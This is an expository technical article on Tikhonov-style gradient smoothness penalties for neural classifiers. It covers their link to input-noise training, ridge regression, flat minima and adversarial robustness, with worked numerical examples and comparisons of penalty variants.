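# Tikhonov-style smoothness penalties for neural classifiers: robustness against flexibility

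## What a smoothness penalty on a classifier is

A smoothness penalty is a term added to a neural network's training objective so that small changes in the network's input cause only small changes in its output. The Tikhonov-style version grows with the squared size of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. It is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who used penalties of this kind to stabilise the solution of integral equations. Researchers have used the penalty to help networks trained on few examples perform well on new ones, and to make classifiers harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs.

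### A classifier and its derivatives

A neural classifier is a function with adjustable weights. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

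The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a single number, such as the loss or one logit, with respect to each input coordinate. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate.

Consider images with only two pixels, a left one of brightness x₁ and a right one of brightness x₂, each between 0 and 1. Images of class A have a bright left pixel and images of class B a dark one, while the right pixel varies at random in both. Suppose that training arrives at the logits

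a = 3x₁ + x₂ for class A, and b = 2 − x₁ for class B.

At the input (0.8, 0.3) the logits are 2.7 and 1.2, the probability of A is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20 if A is correct. The Jacobian's rows are (3, 1) and (−1, 0). The input gradient of the loss is (−0.73, −0.18), so brightening the left pixel lowers the loss four times as fast as brightening the right one.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 1.5. The distance to the boundary is how far the input must move before the prediction changes. For this linear classifier, it equals the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient, (4, 1), which gives about 0.36. Doubling both logits doubles the margin but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance stays the same.

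### Adversarial perturbations

Interest in the distance to the boundary grew after Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found misclassified inputs that looked indistinguishable from correctly classified ones. They suggested that such inputs might be extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as the product of small, intentionally worst-case perturbations and attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Changing every coordinate of a linear function's input by ε can shift the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when the input has thousands of pixels.

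Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within a stated budget ε, such as a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. In the two-pixel example, the attacker fails at (0.8, 0.3) with a budget of 0.3 but succeeds with a budget of 0.4.

For a small budget ε, an attacker can increase the loss by at most about ε times the length of the input gradient. In the example, with ε = 0.1, this estimate gives an increase of 0.075, but the true figure is 0.089 because the loss curves upward. The estimate can fail badly for a deep network, whose output may be flat at one point and steep nearby. Gradient masking occurs when small or uninformative gradients make attacks fail even though misclassified inputs lie close by.

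To make networks more robust, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to raise its loss as much as possible within a limit on the size of the change. A smoothness penalty has the same purpose but does not require constructing the altered inputs.

### Tikhonov's idea

A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Sharpening a blurred photograph is an example. Blurring suppresses fine detail, so reversing it amplifies fine detail, including any noise from the camera. Tikhonov's remedy was to accept a slightly worse fit to the data to get a solution that is small or has small derivatives.

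Learning from examples is ill-posed in the same sense, because infinitely many functions pass through a finite set of points and some of them oscillate violently in between. The regularised objective selects among them:

total objective = loss + λ × penalty.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gives the general form of Tikhonov's penalty for a function y with one input and one output:

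Ω(y) = Σᵣ ∫ hᵣ(x) (dʳy/dxʳ)² dx,

where r runs from 0 to some highest order R and the integral covers an interval of inputs. The term with r = 0 penalises the size of the function, r = 1 its slope and r = 2 its curvature. The weighting functions hᵣ are never negative, and the one for the highest order is strictly positive. They may vary with x, so the penalty can bear harder on some regions than on others. For linear models the minimising function is unique. Deep networks come with no such guarantee.

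The version for networks usually keeps only first derivatives and replaces the integral with an average over the n training examples:

Ω = (1/2n) Σ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)², summed over all examples, outputs k and input coordinates i.

If the outputs are the logits, this is half the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the sum of its squared entries). Other versions penalise the gradient of the loss or the Jacobian of the probabilities. Bishop's main result was that adding a little random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as a penalty of this form.

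The weight λ controls how strongly training favors smoothness over fit. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears. As λ grows to infinity, the best function approaches a constant, which assigns every input the same scores. Bishop describes the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance, because a model that is too rigid misses structure in the data and one that is too flexible reproduces its noise. Developers can also reduce flexibility by removing hidden units or weights, but a penalty lets them keep a large network and make its function smoother.

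### Linear models and ridge regression

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + c, the input gradient is w at every input, and its squared length is the sum of the squared weights. The smoothness penalty is therefore the same as the penalty in ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced to statistics in 1970 and which machine learning researchers call weight decay. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, point out that the same is true of a classifier with a single linear layer, because its weight matrix is the Jacobian of its logits. In the two-pixel example, the squared weights and the squared Jacobian entries both sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 11. The equality does not hold for the gradient of the loss, which also depends on how confident the prediction is.

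Ridge regression also shows how the penalty stabilises a solution. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and t their targets. Minimising ‖Xw − t‖² + λ‖w‖² gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀt.

Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient along each principal direction of the data by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of squares of the training inputs along that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its coefficient and one with s² = 0.1 keeps 9%. Coefficients therefore shrink most in directions where the inputs hardly vary and least squares mostly fits noise. The factor does not depend on whether a direction helps to distinguish the targets.

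### Deep networks: weight decay, flat minima and smoothness

The Jacobian of a deep network is the product of the layers' weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions between them. Those slopes depend on the input, so the Jacobian does too. Varga and colleagues note that, in a fully connected network with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which compute the maximum of zero and their input), the norm of the Jacobian is at most the product of the layers' weight norms. Weight decay lowers this upper bound, but the norm of the Jacobian may be far below it.

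A network with two weights shows the gap. Let f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and suppose it is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(f − 1)². Any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, and all such pairs compute the same function.

| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for positive inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
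| Curvature of the loss in the weights (trace of the Hessian) | 2 | 100.01 |

The last row concerns flat minima, which are easy to confuse with smooth functions. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber studied regions of weight space where the error stays about the same, so that the weights need only low precision. They argued that such a network is simpler and should generalise better. Flatness here concerns changes to the weights with the data held fixed, whereas smoothness concerns changes to the input with the weights held fixed. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used the rescaling in the table to prove that, in a ReLU network, a minimum with non-zero curvature has equivalents of arbitrarily large curvature that compute the same function and therefore have the same input gradient.

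The two properties are nevertheless related. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) proved that, for networks that fit every training example exactly under squared loss, the average squared input gradient is at most the trace of the Hessian multiplied by ‖W₁‖² / min‖xᵢ‖², where W₁ is the first weight matrix and the minimum runs over the training inputs. They also found that the size of the gradient in the weights correlates strongly with its size in the input across solutions reached with different learning rates and batch sizes. The bound does not explain this correlation because the multiplying factor can also change, as *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out. In the table, the bound rises from 2 to about 10,000 while the squared slope stays at 1.

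Researchers still dispute whether flat minima protect against attacks. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, challenges their certificate, a radius within which the loss supposedly cannot rise by more than a set amount. The derivation drops the gradient of the loss at each example on the ground that training has reached a minimum, but at a minimum only the average gradient has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, with three training examples, moving an input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by more than 210 times the formula's limit. The dropped term is a first derivative, the kind of quantity that a smoothness penalty acts on directly.

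### History

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced the idea to neural networks as double backpropagation. They added a function of the Jacobian to the training objective so that small changes in the input would change the output less. Ordinary backpropagation runs backward through the network once to get derivatives, but training on a penalty that contains derivatives requires a second pass. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the gradients by hand, according to Varga and colleagues, and slow hardware limited them to small networks. Bishop's analysis followed four years later.

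The discovery of adversarial examples revived the method, often among researchers who did not know about the earlier work. Varga and colleagues counted several independent rediscoveries, including their own. They had borrowed the idea from a gradient penalty used to train image generators and found the older papers afterwards. Most of the work they reviewed was about robustness, but they reported gains in clean accuracy, especially with few training examples. *DREG* (2026) continues this work by applying a derivative penalty to each layer separately.

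### Flat within a class, changing between classes

A good classifier should give the same output to inputs that differ only in ways that leave the true class unchanged, a property called in-class invariance. It must also give different scores to inputs of different classes, so it should not be smooth everywhere. In the two-pixel example, the ideal logits ignore the right pixel and respond to the left one. An isotropic penalty weighs sensitivity equally in every input direction, so it penalizes both responses at the same rate. An anisotropic penalty weighs some directions more than others and could in principle spare the left pixel, but only if that pixel has been identified as the informative one.

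The same problem arose earlier in image processing. Li, Tai and Yang (2021), in *Generalization Error Analysis of Neural networks with Gradient Based Regularization*, warn that Tikhonov regularisation may oversmooth images and blur their edges. This happens because the penalty squares the slope. A rise from 0 to 1 over a width v has slope 1/v, so the squared slope integrated over that width is 1/v. Halving the width doubles the penalty, so a gradual ramp is always penalised less than a sharp step. Total variation, which penalises the unsquared slope, is 1 at any width. The boundary between two classes is the same kind of edge, but in input space.

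How much this harms a classifier depends on where the edge lies. The usual penalty applies only at the training examples, so a network could in principle be flat around each of them and change steeply in the empty space between the classes. The distance between examples of different classes, called the class separation in input space, determines how much room there is for that change. Varga and colleagues worried that a network might satisfy the penalty at the training points and vary wildly elsewhere, but they reported that ordinary training did not find such solutions in their small-scale experiments. This result is encouraging for robustness, which depends on the neighbourhood of each example. It also suggests that the flattening spreads beyond the training points, possibly into the region where the scores have to change.

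The conflict is certain at the extreme, because a function whose Jacobian is zero everywhere is constant. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) argues that the conflict begins before that point, because a well-trained classifier meets some margin condition that requires non-zero Jacobians at the data. The supporting experiment trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, combining adversarial training, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty. The results indicated that solutions with zero Jacobians do worse at the task.

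## How input noise becomes a gradient penalty

A developer can train a smooth network by adding random noise to the training inputs, without computing any input gradients. Each time an example is used, the program adds a new random vector ξ to the input and keeps the label. This trains the network to give nearly the same output for all inputs close to the example. Experiments had shown by 1991 that this could improve performance on new data, and Bishop set out to find the equivalent penalty.

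### The expansion for squared error

Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and the loss ½(f(x) − t)². The noise has mean zero, each of its coordinates has variance σ², and different coordinates are uncorrelated. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where ∇f is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input coordinates. Write r = f(x) − t for the residual. Substituting the expansion into the loss and keeping terms up to second order in ξ gives

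½(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ ½r² + r ξ·∇f + ½(ξ·∇f)² + ½ r ξᵀHξ.

The next step is to average over the noise. The linear term r ξ·∇f vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In (ξ·∇f)², the products of different coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to σ², which leaves σ²‖∇f‖². For the same reason ξᵀHξ averages to σ² times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. That sum is the Laplacian, Δf. The result is

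expected noisy loss ≈ ½r² + ½σ² [‖∇f‖² + r Δf].

The noise variance thus acts as the penalty weight λ. Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ before the Laplacian term, which direct expansion does not give. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues obtain equal weights for the two terms in *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2018, a technical report dating from 2011). Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis repeat the extra ½ in *Staying on the Manifold* (2025). A numerical example supports equal weights. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, with t = 0 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the exact average loss exceeds the clean loss by 0.03015. The formula above gives 0.03, and the version with the extra ½ gives 0.025.

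For a linear model, the Laplacian and all higher derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact at any noise level. Training a linear model on noisy inputs is ridge regression, with λ = nσ² for n examples.

A second way of splitting the loss is exact for every model and every noise level:

expected noisy loss = ½(f̄(x) − t)² + ½ Var f(x + ξ),

where f̄(x) is the average output over the noise. For small noise the variance is about σ²‖∇f‖² and f̄ is about f + ½σ²Δf. The gradient term therefore measures how much the output spreads within the cloud. The Laplacian term arises because the noisy loss compares the target with the function's local average and not with its value at x.

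### Bishop's argument for dropping the Laplacian term

Only the gradient term is a smoothness penalty. A network could in principle make the Laplacian term arbitrarily negative by making its curvature large and opposite in sign to its residual. This is an artefact of truncating the expansion, because the true noisy loss is never negative. Rifai and colleagues warn that the Laplacian term may encourage high curvature if predictions are too high or too low on average.

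Bishop argued that the Laplacian term is negligible at the end of training under four assumptions. First, the noise is small enough to ignore the higher-order terms. Second, the data set is large enough that the training loss approximates an average over the whole distribution of inputs and targets. Third, the loss at each input averages over the targets that can occur there. Since Δf does not depend on the target, this averaging replaces the residual r with f(x) − ⟨t|x⟩, where ⟨t|x⟩ is the mean target at x, so individual residuals may stay large as long as they cancel. Fourth, the model is flexible enough to represent ⟨t|x⟩, the best possible function under squared loss. Small noise then moves the best function away from ⟨t|x⟩ by an amount of order σ². The Laplacian term multiplies this difference by another σ², which makes it of order σ⁴, as small as the terms the expansion already ignores.

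This shows that the Laplacian term is tiny at the minimum, but removing it could still move the minimum. A term can be zero at a point and still have a nonzero slope there, and that slope affects where the minimum lies. For example, suppose that the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the targets follow sin(kx). An unrestricted model trained with Gaussian noise learns the same wave with its height multiplied by exp(−σ²k²/2). If the gradient penalty ½σ²f′² replaces the noise, the factor is 1/(1 + σ²k²).

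| σk (size of the noise relative to the wave) | Height after training with noise | Height after training with the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

The penalty flattens the wave about twice as much as the noise does when the noise is small, but large noise nearly erases a wave that the penalty partly preserves. Bishop's statement that both objectives have the same minimising function is therefore true only as σ goes to zero, where neither the noise nor the penalty has any effect. The discrepancy also affects his proposed shortcut of training without noise and then correcting the weights with a single formula, because the correction is of order σ², the same order as the error from leaving out the Laplacian term.

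### The argument from fitting the training data

Jacobsen and colleagues drop the Laplacian term for a different reason. A network with more weights than training examples can often fit every target exactly. The residual is then zero at each training input, so the Laplacian term vanishes however curved the function is. This argument doesn't require a large data set or averaging over targets. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds artefacts to brain recordings during training, states the equivalence for squared error when either the residual or the noise-weighted Hessian trace is near zero. It describes the approximation as increasingly precise as the model converges.

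Exact fitting also closes the gap in Bishop's argument. Many functions fit the same finite training set exactly, and the Laplacian term is zero for all of them. As σ goes to zero, only the gradient term distinguishes between them, so the noisy loss is lowest for the function with the smallest average squared gradient at the training inputs. In Bishop's setting, a single function was already the best, so the noise could only distort it.

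The premise is hard to satisfy because the network has to fit the whole cloud of noisy inputs around each example during training. It can do so only if the clouds of examples with different targets hardly overlap. If two people have given the same image different labels, no function can fit both labels.

### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, for which the penalty has a different form. Take two classes with labels t = 0 and t = 1, let z be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0, and let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability of class 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − t and the second derivative is p(1 − p). Expanding as before gives

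expected noisy loss ≈ loss + ½σ² [p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² + (p − t)Δz].

Bishop drops the Laplacian term on the same premises, since the best p at x is the true probability of class 1, which is also the mean label there. This leaves the penalty ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇z‖². He writes it in terms of the probability, as ‖∇p‖² divided by p(1 − p), and notes that it does not have the standard Tikhonov form because its weight depends on the output.

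The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99, so an undecided prediction gets about 25 times the penalty of a confident one with the same logit gradient. The penalty fades as training makes the network more confident, even when the confident prediction is wrong, because p = 0.01 gives the same weight as p = 0.99.

Training can therefore shrink this penalty by making the network more confident instead of smoother. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the difference between the logits is 1.5 at the input (0.8, 0.3), its gradient is (4, 1), and p is 0.82. With σ = 0.2, the formula gives a rise in the loss of 0.051, which is close to the true value. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary where it was and increases the squared gradient a hundredfold, but p(1 − p) falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the formula gives a rise of only 0.00001. The true rise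 is about 0.13, because the noise carries the input across the boundary about 3% of the time and the rescaled classifier is then confidently wrong. The penalty doesn't account for this risk because it depends only on derivatives at the training input, whereas training on sampled noise would expose it.

The argument from fitting the training data is also weaker for cross-entropy. If the correct label is 1 and p = 0.99, the residual is −0.01 and the weight on the squared gradient is 0.0099. Both approach zero at the same rate as p approaches 1, so fitting the data more closely does not by itself make the Laplacian term small compared with the gradient term. Scaling up the logits does, because doubling them quadruples ‖∇z‖² but only doubles Δz.

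With more than two classes, the gradient penalty becomes

½σ² Tr(JᵀSJ), with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is now the vector of class probabilities. For each input coordinate, this measures how much the derivatives of the logits differ between classes, giving more weight to the classes that the network considers likely. A change that raises all the logits together incurs no penalty, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

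### Noise that is large or not centred on zero

The expansion is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the function changes. For Gaussian noise, the next term is σ⁴/8 times the Laplacian of the loss's Laplacian, which can be large near a sharp boundary.

With very large noise, the noisy inputs from different classes overlap and the labels become unpredictable. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. It multiplied the training inputs by 1 + κZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise, and tested the networks on clean images. This adds noise with variance κ²xᵢ² to each coordinate xᵢ, so bright pixels receive more noise than dark ones. For a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, κ of about 0.2 could raise clean accuracy.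 Beyond that, accuracy fell steadily, reaching 49.88% at κ = 1.8, and a convolutional network showed the same decline.

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, likewise observe that noise often lowers clean accuracy because it makes the features of different classes harder to tell apart. They add a class-separating loss to counter this, and prove that training with Gaussian noise reduces the curvature of the loss in input space. The expansion gives reason to expect this reduction, because for any smooth loss the noise adds, to leading order, ½σ² times the Laplacian of the loss, which is the sum of its curvatures along all input axes.

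The noise must also have mean zero, or the linear term survives the averaging. Impulse noise overwrites randomly chosen pixels, for example with black or white. If the two are equally likely, a pixel of brightness 0.8 moves on average towards 0.5, so its noise has a nonzero mean. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) finds a linear term in its expansion for impulse noise, proportional to the noise level and to the input gradient of the loss. Unlike a squared gradient, this term can have either sign, and the paper treats it as a penalty only after replacing it with an upper bound.

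### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of input space, and its slope jumps at the kinks between them. Its Laplacian is zero everywhere except on the kinks, where it does not exist. Noise carries inputs across the kinks, so the approximation is not exact, even though software that computes derivatives at the training inputs will return a Laplacian of zero.

Suppose the single unit f(x) = max(0, x) has a training example at x = −0.1 with target 0, and the input noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1. The residual, gradient and Laplacian are all zero there, so the expansion gives no increase in the loss. The true increase is about 0.0004, because the noise pushes the input past the kink 16% of the time. For an example with zero residual far inside the sloping region, the increase would be 0.005. Training with noise therefore discourages slopes within a few σ of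 an example, as well as at the example itself.

The noise also changes the average output. At x = 0 the unit outputs 0 without noise, but 0.04 on average with it. A deep network may have many kinks that the noise can cross, and their effects can add up to a shift like the one the Laplacian describes for a smooth function. This shift matters wherever the residual is not zero.

Rifai and colleagues tested both ReLU and the smooth hyperbolic tangent, and were surprised to find that the ReLU networks gained less from input noise than from the gradient penalty. They do not attribute this result to ReLU's kinks, and the noise level that suited one activation function may not have suited the other.

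### High-dimensional inputs

Adding noise of standard deviation σ to each of d coordinates moves the input by a distance of about σ√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is about 388. With brightness between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.1 moves the image by about 39. Limiting the distance to 0.5 would require a σ of about 0.0013.

The expansion can still hold when the noise moves an input by about σ√d, because almost all of that movement is at right angles to any particular direction, including the gradient. The linear part of the output therefore typically changes by σ‖∇f‖, whatever the dimension. Two images also remain distinguishable under the noise if the distance between them is many times σ, even when it is less than σ√d, because only the noise along the line joining them can confuse one with the other.

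The Laplacian can be large even when a function is almost straight along each coordinate, because it adds up the second derivatives over all of them. If these average only 0.001, their sum over 150,528 coordinates is about 151. With σ = 0.1, the average output then shifts by about 0.75, which could be a substantial part of a margin.

In high dimension, random noise also changes the output much less than an attack of the same length. Noise of length σ√d typically changes a linear function as much as a step of length σ along the gradient. For the 224 × 224 image, the noise is 388 times as long as the step. A network can therefore tolerate noise of length 39 and still fail against a far smaller change in the worst direction.

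Most of the noisy images are also unlike any real image. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that if the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to that surface with high probability. They therefore project the noise onto the surface's tangent directions, which restricts the penalty to those directions.

### Theory for deep and overparametrised networks

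Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to networks with Gaussian noise at the input and at every hidden layer. They expanded the effect of the noise through all the layers and averaged it out. The expected addition to the loss is

½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(JₖᵀSJₖ) + remainder,

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations of layer k, σₖ² is the noise variance at that layer, and S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For squared error S is the identity matrix, and for cross-entropy it is the matrix given above. With noise at the input alone, only the term k = 0 remains. The remainder contains everything else, including the Laplacian term. A simplified formula that they give for classification keeps only the diagonal of S, which can change the result considerably.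 In the two-pixel example the trace is 2.5, but the diagonal alone gives 1.6.

To test whether the remainder matters, they estimated it by averaging 1,000 noisy losses, using networks with six layers of 256 units and noise variances from 0.1 to 4. Across 250 random initialisations, the penalty was always larger than the remainder on both CIFAR-10 and a data set of house prices, and it stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. These results support the approximation more than its small-noise derivation would suggest, but a remainder smaller than the penalty can still be a sizeable fraction of it, and the measurements stop early in training. In longer runs with a noise variance of 0.1, networks trained with noise and networks trained with the penalty had similar test losses throughout.

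As in the wave example, the penalty is heaviest on high frequencies, because functions that oscillate rapidly have a large average squared gradient. When noise is added at every layer, the layers nearest the output are penalized most, because the derivatives of later layers appear in more of the Jacobians. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) studies noise on the weights, which leads to other penalties.

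Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, did not need to assume small noise, but they studied a simpler model. In a random-feature model, the first layer has fixed random weights F and training adjusts only the output weights w. They made ℓ noisy copies of each training input and let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow together. As ℓ also grows, training on the copies becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a different activation function and the added penalty

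½ wᵀ(aFᵀF + bI)w,

where a and b depend on the noise level and the activation function. The part with FᵀF is proportional to the squared length of Fw, which is the model's average input gradient up to a constant. The part with bI is ordinary weight decay. The result matches the exact split given earlier, with the changed activation function supplying the local average and the penalty supplying the variance. In simulations, 180 copies per example came close to the limit.

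The assumption that a network fits its training data may not hold when noise is added to the inputs. In Dhifallah and Lu's results for small ℓ, a model needs about n features to fit n examples exactly without noise, and about ℓn to fit ℓ noisy copies of each example. A program that draws new noise at every step effectively keeps increasing ℓ, so a model of fixed size eventually cannot fit all the noisy inputs, and its residuals need not be zero. The theory rests on a conjecture that certain nonlinear features behave like Gaussian variables, which Dhifallah and Lu supported with simulations but did not prove.

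In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) showed that a gradient step on the first-layer weights of a two-layer network consists mainly of two components. One is aligned with the inputs weighted by the residuals, the network's remaining errors. The other is aligned with the direction in which the inputs vary most. Isotropic noise adds the same variance to every direction, so the dominant direction stands out less. Sufficiently strong noise suppresses the component along that direction while preserving the residual-aligned one. In a simulation with ReLU units, 1,000 input dimensions and 750 examples, noise of variance 0.25 made a suppressed residual-aligned component reappear.

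Noise may therefore help in a way that the smoothness penalty does not describe, by steering early learning away from a prominent but uninformative feature. The same effect could be harmful if the prominent feature separates the classes. The paper also finds that a Jacobian penalty has the opposite effect. This does not contradict Bishop's equivalence, because that penalty concerns derivatives with respect to the weights.

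### When noise and the penalty give different classifiers

The penalty represents the average effect of the noise, but a program that samples noise uses one random draw at a time. In a single draw, the linear term r ξ·∇f does not cancel. Its typical size is proportional to σ, while the penalty is proportional to σ², so for small noise and a non-zero residual the linear term is larger than the penalty. Averaging over M draws reduces the linear term's typical size by a factor of √M but requires M times as much computation.

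In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied how this randomness affects training. With noise throughout the network, errors in the weight updates are skewed and heavy-tailed, so very large errors are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Their theory implies that such errors can keep training away from the minima of the intended objective. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, convolutional networks trained with an approximation of the penalty consistently had lower test loss than networks trained with sampled noise. In separate experiments, using more noise draws per step improved training loss. The earlier paper by Camuto and colleagues emphasised the similarity of the two kinds of training, so the difference is probably one of degree. Neither paper compared the two methods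 under adversarial attack.

A second difference would remain even with unlimited noise draws, because the penalty restricts the function only at the training inputs, while the noise covers a region around them. Suppose a model that can represent any function is trained on two points, x = −1 with target −1 and x = 1 with target 1. With Gaussian noise, the best function is tanh(x/σ²), which changes sign halfway between the points. With the gradient penalty, any function that fits both points and is flat there has zero loss and zero penalty. Such a function could change sign at 0.9, so a small perturbation of the second example would cross the boundary. Real networks cannot represent every function equally easily, and the small experiments by Varga and colleagues found no such solutions.

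Rifai and colleagues compared the methods directly on handwritten digits. They trained hyperbolic-tangent networks on MNIST, on a black-and-white version of it, and on USPS, a smaller set of digits. The best noise level was σ = 0.1.

| Training method | Test error, MNIST | Test error, black-and-white MNIST | Test error, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or noise | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
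| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

On MNIST, the scores for noise and the penalty differ by two images out of 10,000, as expected if the two are nearly equivalent. Combining them did best on all three data sets. The proposed explanation is that evaluating the penalty at noisy inputs also penalises the squared second derivatives, which keeps the function flat over a wider region. However, the gain is small, at 12 images on MNIST and about five on USPS, and either method alone might have matched it at a different strength.

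## Which gradient is penalised, and in which norm

In noise training, the loss function and the noise determine how heavily each derivative is penalised. A developer who writes the penalty directly has to choose which function to differentiate and how to measure the size of the gradient. These choices affect how much computation the penalty needs, which attacks it is suited to defend against, and how a network can lower it without becoming more robust.

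### Loss, logits and class differences

Double backpropagation penalises the squared L2 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez revived it in 2018 as a defence against adversarial attacks. Varga and colleagues report that Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that the perturbations that fooled their networks were easier for people to see and interpret.

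Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits, which does not depend on the label. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, start from the fact that a prediction depends only on differences between logits. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty for K classes is

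(1/K²) Σ ‖∇zₖ − ∇zⱼ‖², summed over all k and j,

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Expanding the squares turns this into (2/K) Σₖ ‖∇zₖ − ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average of the K logit gradients. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is therefore the Frobenius penalty with the part common to all classes removed, multiplied by 2/K.

In the two-pixel example, the logit gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 0), so the squared Frobenius norm is 11 and the cross-Lipschitz penalty is 8.5. Subtracting the average of the two logits from each would lower the squared Frobenius norm to 8.5 as well, without changing any probability. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore remove the average logit without changing its fit, after which the two penalties differ only by the constant factor.

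The gradient of the loss combines the same logit gradients with unequal weights. Varga and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy it equals Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, rewrite this to compare it with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. Let mⱼ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of class j. Then

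∇L = −Σⱼ pⱼ ∇mⱼ, summed over the wrong classes.

In the loss gradient, each wrong class appears only through its difference from the correct class, weighted by the wrong class's probability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty weights all pairs of classes equally. With ten classes, 36 of the 45 pairs compare two wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, only 0.2% of the pairs include the correct one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues interpret the loss gradient's unequal weights as reflecting the idea that only points near the decision boundary need a smaller gradient. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, strong cross-Lipschitz penalties gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than strong penalties on the loss gradient.

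A class with low probability can still be close, however. Suppose one wrong class has probability 0.1 and ∇mⱼ of length 1, and another has probability 0.001 and ∇mⱼ of length 100. Both contribute a vector of length 0.1 to the loss gradient. If the logits are linear, the boundary with the first class is about 2.2 away and the boundary with the second is about 0.07 away. The steeper difference would contribute 10,000 times as much to the cross-Lipschitz penalty as the shallower one.

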